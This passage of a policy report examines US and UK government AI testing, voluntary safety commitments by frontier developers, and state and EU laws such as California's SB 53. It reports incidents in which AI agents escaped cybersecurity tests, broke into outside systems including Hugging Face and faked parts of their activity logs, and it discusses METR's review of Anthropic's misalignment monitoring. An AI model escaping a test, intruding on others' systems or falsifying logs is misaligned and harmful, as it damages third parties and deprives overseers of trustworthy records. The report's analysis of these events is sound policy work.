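CAISI has also stopped publishing. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao 2026) relays a report that the administration told it in June to stop releasing assessments of leading models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. There are sensible reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps with hacking could help hackers, but the 2024 reports show that testers can publish scores and methods without giving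 such help. A White House office has also declined to hand over key documents on the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

While CAISI's findings stay unpublished, there is little evidence to settle concerns about its independence. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money, which it needs. In August, the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, as Wang (2026) reports in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The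 change followed a dispute about census research, not AI, but NIST is part of the same department.

Liu cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

Federal testing also happens outside CAISI. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a NIST service launched in July that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. Such data could be useful because a model may score well on a public test simply by having seen the questions in training.

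### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain started at about the same time and went further. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of a government department, and no statute set it up or gives it power over developers. The Congressional Research Service describes both Britain and the United States as having taken a measured approach to regulating AI.

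The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, several of them recruited from leading AI companies and universities, and it gives away the software it uses to run its tests. In December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's two latest models, with their safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. For that test, the institute had to build a realistic network, obtain the models without safeguards and know enough about hacking to interpret what they did.

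Control of the budget explains the difference better than pay does. A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament controls the budget, so Rishi Sunak could promise £100 million and deliver it. An American president can order an agency to set up an institute, but only Congress can fund it, and Congress has never given the American institute much money. The British institute has advertised senior research jobs at up to about £145,000, which is less than the American ceiling. Salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco, and some researchers there will accept less for public service, but so will some Americans.

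The British institute also survived a change of government when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. Labour later narrowed the institute's focus to security, much as Trump did with CAISI. The new ministers had supported the institute in opposition, so it did not face the test that CAISI did in 2025.

Britain has shown that a government can learn to measure frontier AI without a regulatory statute, but developers decide which models to share. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies that had promised pre-release access at the British summit had not yet given it. Access improved later, but the institute still cannot legally require it.

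### The ability to measure and the power to act

If CAISI finds that an unreleased model can plan a serious cyberattack, it can tell the developer and brief other officials, but it cannot delay the release, order a fix or warn the public on its own authority. The voluntary review process under the June 2026 executive order does not change this.

The Commerce Department did restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's frontier models that month. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the company then disabled both models for all customers. The order rested on export-control law, which does not require any test by CAISI. It was therefore much more forceful than anything CAISI could do, but the government published no evaluation that would let outsiders judge whether it was proportionate.

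Access does not guarantee that an agency can use what it learns. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in about the second week of June. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the White House had not yet set clear terms for how the agency should use it.

A good argument for keeping testers and regulators apart is that companies may hand over models without safeguards partly because CAISI cannot punish them for what it finds. If CAISI could also block releases, companies that had a choice would probably share less. The National Transportation Safety Board shows how separation can work. It investigates plane crashes but cannot write aviation rules, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's job. But Congress gave the board the power to subpoena evidence, and the board publishes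 its findings, so the regulator has to answer them in public. CAISI cannot subpoena evidence, has stopped publishing, and has no regulator to receive its results.

The tests for frontier AI are now fairly good, but the government's powers over it are weak or improvised. The opposite was true of pipelines before 2021, when TSA had broad powers but only a handful of employees who could have used them.

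### What mandates built and what a new president could undo

Mandates have most strengthened the government's oversight of its own AI. Agencies now have chief AI officers and AI inventories, and both outlasted the change of president. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also gave NIST a lasting role in AI standards by ordering it to write its AI Risk Management Framework.

Frontier testing rests on weaker foundations:

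| Part of capacity | CAISI in late 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | What US mandates supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Small team, with recent departures | More than 100 technical staff | A hiring drive in 2023, partly reversed in 2025 |
| Money | $10 million a year | About eight times as much | A small sum in yearly spending acts |
| Legal authority over developers | None | None | None |
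| Access | Voluntary agreements with at least five developers | Voluntary | Compulsory reports, revoked in January 2025 |
| Independence | Informal reporting to the White House; no current publication | Part of a department; publishes results | No specific protection |
| Continuity | No permanent director | Kept by a new government in 2024 | No statute of its own |

Most of what Biden's order built for this purpose was easy to remove. Trump ended the reporting duty on his first day, and the instruction to stop publishing apparently needed no formal procedure. The testing programme survived and grew because the new administration wanted to know about security threats and Chinese competitors, and the companies were willing to continue. Liu's expectation that voluntary arrangements build technical skill in government holds up reasonably well here, because staff gained experience from 40 evaluations.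 But only a small number of people have that experience, and the government loses some of it whenever one of them leaves.

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But a statute alone would not keep CAISI's posts filled. In 2020 Congress required the personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists, and the office missed its deadline.

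## Voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers

CAISI can test unreleased models only because developers let it. Providing that access is one of many safety promises that developers have made since 2023 to two presidents, foreign governments and the public. Nearly all of these promises carried no legal penalty for breaking them when they were made. Their force therefore depends on what else a company could lose if it refuses to sign, rewrites its own rules or withdraws.

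### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test models before release, using both staff and outsiders, for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons;
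- share information about dangerous abilities, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with each other and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can do, where they fail and how people should not use them;
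- do research on AI's risks to society;
- build AI that helps with major problems such as disease and climate change.

Outsiders can check whether a company published a report with a new model or pays people who find flaws. But hardly any large AI company could fail to keep the last promise.

The commitments were also narrow at first. As Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. It would not have covered new models from a company that stayed slightly behind its strongest rival. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

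The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Some of the commitments soon gained legal backing, when Biden's order that October required companies to report on their safety tests and protection of model weights. The commitments became purely voluntary again when Trump revoked the order.

### How well companies kept them

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

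The rubric measures only what companies disclose, a limitation that matters most for security. A company with excellent defences has good reasons not to describe them, so it could score zero even if its weights were hard to steal. Customers and legislators had no way to tell whether a company that scored zero was careful or careless. Biden's reporting duty would have given the government some of the missing information in confidence.

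High scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 and published the results in March 2023, four months before it signed the commitments. The study measures how closely companies' actions matched the commitments, but some companies would have done much of this anyway.

Later evidence suggests that companies did not become more open. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index's criteria changed between the two editions, so part of the fall may come from harder criteria.

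### The Seoul commitments and company frameworks

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Samsung, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and most of the large American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

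In its framework, each company had to set thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would respond if a model reached one. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Companies also promised to explain how outsiders, such as governments and independent evaluators, took part in assessing the risks.

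This was much more specific than the 2023 text because it named a document and a date and required companies to say in advance what would make them stop. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached them.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sets levels of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. No law required those safeguards, so the release is a fairly good example of a framework working as designed. However, Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself.

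Other signatories did less. xAI published only a draft by the Paris deadline, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the usual safety documentation some weeks later. That August, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to rule on whether it was.

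Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies gave a number for how much risk they would accept, or said which abilities would make them pause development.

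This is a demanding standard, because those older industries have decades of accident data to estimate risks from and AI developers do not. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, since stating them was one of the main things companies promised in Seoul. The scores also don't measure whether a company follows its document.

### What outsiders can conclude from a risk report

Anthropic goes further than most developers by publishing reports on the risks of its own models. In one, it concluded that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims it did not intend (misalignment). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, checked this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

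METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

The reason for a low risk estimate matters as much as the estimate, because risk may stay low as models improve if safeguards are keeping it down, but could rise with the next release if it is low only because current models are limited. Someone who read only the headline of Anthropic's report would miss this distinction.

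Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold such material, since describing a gap in monitoring might help someone exploit it. But outsiders learned that the public version was too favourable only because Anthropic had let METR see the rest. A company with more to hide could decline a review.

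### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's voluntary review began as a more ambitious plan. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, recounts that Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, after his former AI czar, David Sacks, reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed a scaled-back version in private on June 2.

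The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST, CAISI's parent, has only an advisory role.

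The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. These partners get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before hackers have the same tools.

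CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) describes the order as asking companies to share previews before public release. The preview period comes earlier, before the release to trusted partners, and 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that allowed two days would still be within the order's terms. The order also does not specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming.

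The designation depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was unusually helpful for making biological weapons would not qualify on that basis. The Japanese site Cloud Watch (2026) reported in August that open-weight models, which anyone can download, also fall outside the review. If so, the gap is awkward, because a developer can restrict or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

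Under Section 3(c), the review provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This is narrower than a ban on regulation. The section cannot bind Congress, and another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review might not feel voluntary for long. When most companies join a voluntary framework, it can become the standard for judging all of them, and those that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. The public also had no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually does with federal standards. Companies that join have to show valuable unreleased products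 to the government and rely on its promises of confidentiality.

Little is known about how the review has worked. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reported negotiations at the start of July. Late that month, it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was truly voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, notes that the White House met the 60-day deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported the same day that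 developers could see it.

The text of the arrangement was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second uncertainty affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on the same companies for access to models.

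The NSA may have good reason to keep its measurements secret, but there seems to be much less reason to keep the public from knowing who may submit a model, how long reviews last or what developers promise when they take part.

### Private negotiations and the September accord

On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were separately negotiating secret safety measures. AI models had recently broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers, and companies were offering ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. Members of Congress attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the measures overlap with the unpublished framework.

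A company that breaks a published promise risks embarrassment and possibly a Federal Trade Commission case for deception, while one that breaks a secret promise risks only the displeasure of the officials who know about it. That may be enough to hold the company to its promise when those officials control large contracts, but customers, courts and Congress have no role.

The next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was public. Trump signed it on September 29 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that it concerns AI in general, despite its name. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

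The text is about a page long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes much of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
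2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the language on hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. Voluntary text had the advantage of speed here, since the companies agreed on wording about a new danger within about two months, while CIRCIA's reporting rule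 is still unfinished after four and a half years.

The accord also improves on the 2023 commitments by calling for outsiders to examine a company's controls as well as its models. But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A company with weak controls could pass if they work as planned. Choi's objection to the Cybersecurity Framework applies here too, since the accord contains no test that every company must meet.

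The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that it does not say what companies should do if they cannot fix a problem. In Seoul they had promised not to develop or deploy a model in that case. The accord also leaves the auditors' findings with the company and its board, and does not require them to publish the findings or give them to the government. METR's public review of Anthropic therefore goes beyond what the accord calls for.

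Much of the rest was already common practice. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024. Yet on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If that is right, the company's weakness was in how it responded to people who saw the danger, and another committee will help only if executives have to respond to it.

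Companies sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, but the decision was the company's alone, and it could have proceeded.

No one is clearly responsible for enforcing the accord. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes this as a board he was considering, with no members named. In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is unclear whether this group replaced the board or has any say over the accord.

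The signatories seem to disagree about what comes next. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in laws or regulations over time. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the same day, Trump promised never to stifle the technology, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

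The timing fits a strategy of forestalling legislation, since the signing came on the day senators blocked an AI bill and five weeks before the midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But it would be odd for companies to sign the clause on codification if their only aim was to avoid a law, even though the clause commits them to little, as it sets no date and doesn't require anyone to support a bill.

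### When a company declines, changes its rules or leaves

Company frameworks have changed often, and some changes weakened them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were advancing rapidly.

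That is the free-riding problem from the economic models, described by someone facing it. A company that stops as promised falls behind if its rivals continue, so the promises that would set a company back most are the first to weaken. Anthropic kept or added less demanding ones, including regular risk reports, which gave METR something to review. This pattern is a reason to expect voluntary practice to produce information more reliably than restraint.

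Companies can also stop publicizing a promise. In March 2025, after Biden had left office, Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from a page on its website. When journalists noticed, the company said it still stood by them and would say so more clearly. Press attention prompted that response, but only because someone had been comparing versions of the page.

| Arrangement | If a company declines | If it changes its own rules | If it leaves |
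|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Criticism at most | No restriction | No procedure for leaving, and nobody keeps watch |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Criticism at most, even for signatories that published no framework | It may do so, but should be open about how it carries out the commitments | No procedure for leaving |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | It loses its say over trusted partners and may face informal pressure | Its own rules play no part in the review | It can stop submitting models |
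| Private measures, August 2026 | Possibly a risk to federal contracts | Outsiders would not know | Outsiders would not know |
| White House accord, 2026 | Possibly the president's displeasure | The auditor would check the new controls | No procedure for leaving |

State and European laws have since attached legal duties to some of the largest developers' frameworks. The purely voluntary arrangements that come closest to having consequences depend on the government's power as a customer and its existing legal powers. Liu argues that officials should deliberately use the government's buying power, as they did with the Cybersecurity Framework, because AI companies want federal contracts for both the money and the reputation. A contract could require a company to follow its published framework and to give notice before weakening it. Officials would have to be willing to stop buying from a company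 that broke the terms, which is difficult when only a few companies make the most capable models and the government wants to use all of them.

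## How states and the European Union have turned voluntary AI practice into law

Until January 2026, an American developer that ignored its own safety framework broke no law written for AI. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, or face possible penalties. The law came after a governor's veto and an expert report, so California is a good case for examining whether a study displaced regulation or led to it.

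### From a veto to an expert report

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have needed safeguards before training began, a way to shut the model down and an outside auditor. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and set up a state board to oversee them.

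Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to a law that singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence and pointed to work already under way, including guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was writing. That guidance was voluntary, and the institute's priorities changed under Trump within nine months of the veto.

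The governor also asked three academics to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Voluntary federal work and a new study thus both served as reasons to refuse a binding bill that had passed both houses. This looks like a clear case of studies and voluntary work substituting for binding rules, although Newsom could have vetoed SB 1047 without commissioning a study. The study may have made the veto easier to defend, but it also kept the issue under discussion.

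### What the report recommended and what became law

Bommasani and colleagues published the final report on June 17, 2025. They called their approach "trust but verify". They argued that developers know most about their own models, so the state should let them manage the risks but make them disclose what they do and let outsiders check it. They did not endorse any bill. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53, until then a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the report's recommendations for the new provisions.

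The final law matches the report closely in its subjects and less closely in its strength:

| What the report recommended | What SB 53 requires | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices | Large developers publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it | Any minimum standard for the framework |
| Disclosure of security practices | The framework covers the protection of unreleased model weights | Any minimum level of security |
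| Disclosure of testing before release | A report with each new model summarises the risk assessments and how far outsiders took part | How much access outside testers had, and what they may not reveal |
| Independent risk assessment, with legal protection for the assessors | The framework describes how the developer uses third parties | Compulsory audits, and the legal protection |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Contractors; other employees rely on general state law |
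| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the public may report them too | Most incidents in which nobody dies or suffers injury |
| Thresholds that officials can update | The Department of Technology recommends changes every year | Any power to make the changes without new legislation |
| Disclosure of training data and of models' effects on society | Nothing | Both, though a 2024 state law covers training data |

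Several of the gaps in the last column date from the summer of 2025. A September analysis by the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13 ways amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. Wiener dropped the audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The main duties now apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, though one developer, Anthropic, supported the bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

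The report was clearly a precursor to SB 53, since the legislature cited it in the law's opening findings and adopted much of its structure. This route delayed legislation by a year and left out SB 1047's strongest duties. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have advanced state policy by about two years. That estimate is speculative, because companies would probably have challenged the bill's ban on "unreasonable" risk in court.

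### Which duties depend on the company's own text

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company responds to incidents and when it uses outside assessors. But the company only has to describe its approach to each one. It chooses the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous and decides what to do when a model reaches them. If the company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

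AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a legislative finding that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The law requires all large companies to do what the more careful ones were already doing. A company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

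SB 53 also imposes duties that do not depend on what the company wrote. A developer must report critical safety incidents, must not retaliate against the employees the law protects, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. State AI law previously required none of this, so these duties go beyond voluntary practice.

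One clause of SB 53 could also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable in California courts. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, but if it does so and fails to meet the document's standards, it violates SB 53.

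### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3 Codex model. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said these were missing. OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework. The dispute shows that a rule is hard to enforce when the regulated company wrote it, because the company can say what it intended and later rewrite unclear passages.

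A harder case for SB 53 came in the summer, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Yet a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

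The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July 2025 draft had no condition about catastrophic risk. That earlier wording might well have covered the attack, because Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered it too.

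The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and the company limited what outside investigators could examine. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and in November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. California was able to respond, but its new reporting system had not supplied the information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

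The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked for stricter rules after the attack. Pipeline companies made a similar shift after the Colonial shutdown. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to implement laws like SB 53, also concludes that California needs better reporting of serious incidents and more capacity to evaluate models. Some of its authors also worked on the 2025 report, so they are hardly neutral about the approach. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which would benefit from the expertise, and another, Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

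SB 53 also requires yearly reports on incidents, whistleblower complaints and the law's definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027. No clause requires legislators to act on them. The incident report could also contain very little if the Hugging Face attack did not qualify for it.

### New York and Illinois

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which required incident reports within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. The agreed version kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

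The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which built the Cybersecurity Framework's functions into its rules for banks and insurers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which is too new to have an enforcement record.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that this is the right way to begin, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Similar laws also spare companies from conflicting requirements. But New York's experience suggests that once California had settled on a light law, its terms became the obvious compromise for a state that had wanted a stricter one.

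### NIST's AI framework as a legal defence

The state laws on frontier models grew out of companies' own documents. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework entered state law differently, as a defence for companies accused of breaking other rules.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 gave NIST two years to write the AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST published it a few weeks late. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies. "Map" covers the setting in which an organisation will use a system and who could be harmed. "Measure" covers testing those risks, and "manage" covers deciding how to respond. The framework also describes seven qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness, but like the Cybersecurity Framework, it has no pass mark. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists 12 risks and suggests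 actions for each.

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. It gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while otherwise complying with NIST's framework or a comparable one. Like Ohio, Colorado left judges to decide what complying meant.

No court got the chance, because Colorado's legislature delayed the act from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. The new law dropped the duty of care and the compulsory risk programmes. NIST's framework had been relevant to those parts of the act, so it lost the legal role the act had given it.

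Texas has kept its version. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional harms, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it discovers the violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to adopt the profile, but probably a weak one, because the state must first show that the company intended the harm, and a company that intended it is unlikely to have discovered it through careful review.

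The Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile, which keeps the defence up to date without further legislation. It also lets the federal government change the meaning of a Texas statute. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI framework, and a revision of the profile would automatically apply in Texas courts.

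### Europe's code of practice

The European Union reversed the usual order. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, created the binding duties, and the voluntary text explaining how to meet them came afterwards.

Since August 2, 2025, the act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the act covers more models.

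Because these duties are short and general, the act called for a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers. The Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025, more than two months late. Under a mild forcing clause in the act, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules if no adequate code had been ready by August.

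Signatories to the code's safety chapter commit to much more than SB 53 requires. They must consider four named risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before selling a model, they must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must normally use independent outside evaluators, and they must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. GovAI notes that they also commit to describing how they intend a model to behave.

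Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to meet the underlying duties either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and can cite the code as evidence that they comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign have to persuade the Commission that they meet the same duties in another adequate way. Ohio's safe harbour for data security offers a similar choice, except that an Ohio company that ignores the listed frameworks breaks no law.

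The Commission could not fine anyone over these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to tell how the Commission will use these powers. In 2026 EU legislators also agreed to postpone the act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, until at least December 2027.

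Critics of the AI Act worry that it keeps new products out of Europe. Developers have sometimes released models late in the EU and Britain, or not at all, according to a June 2026 study listed by GovAI. But the act does not apply in Britain, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

### Britain's decision to wait

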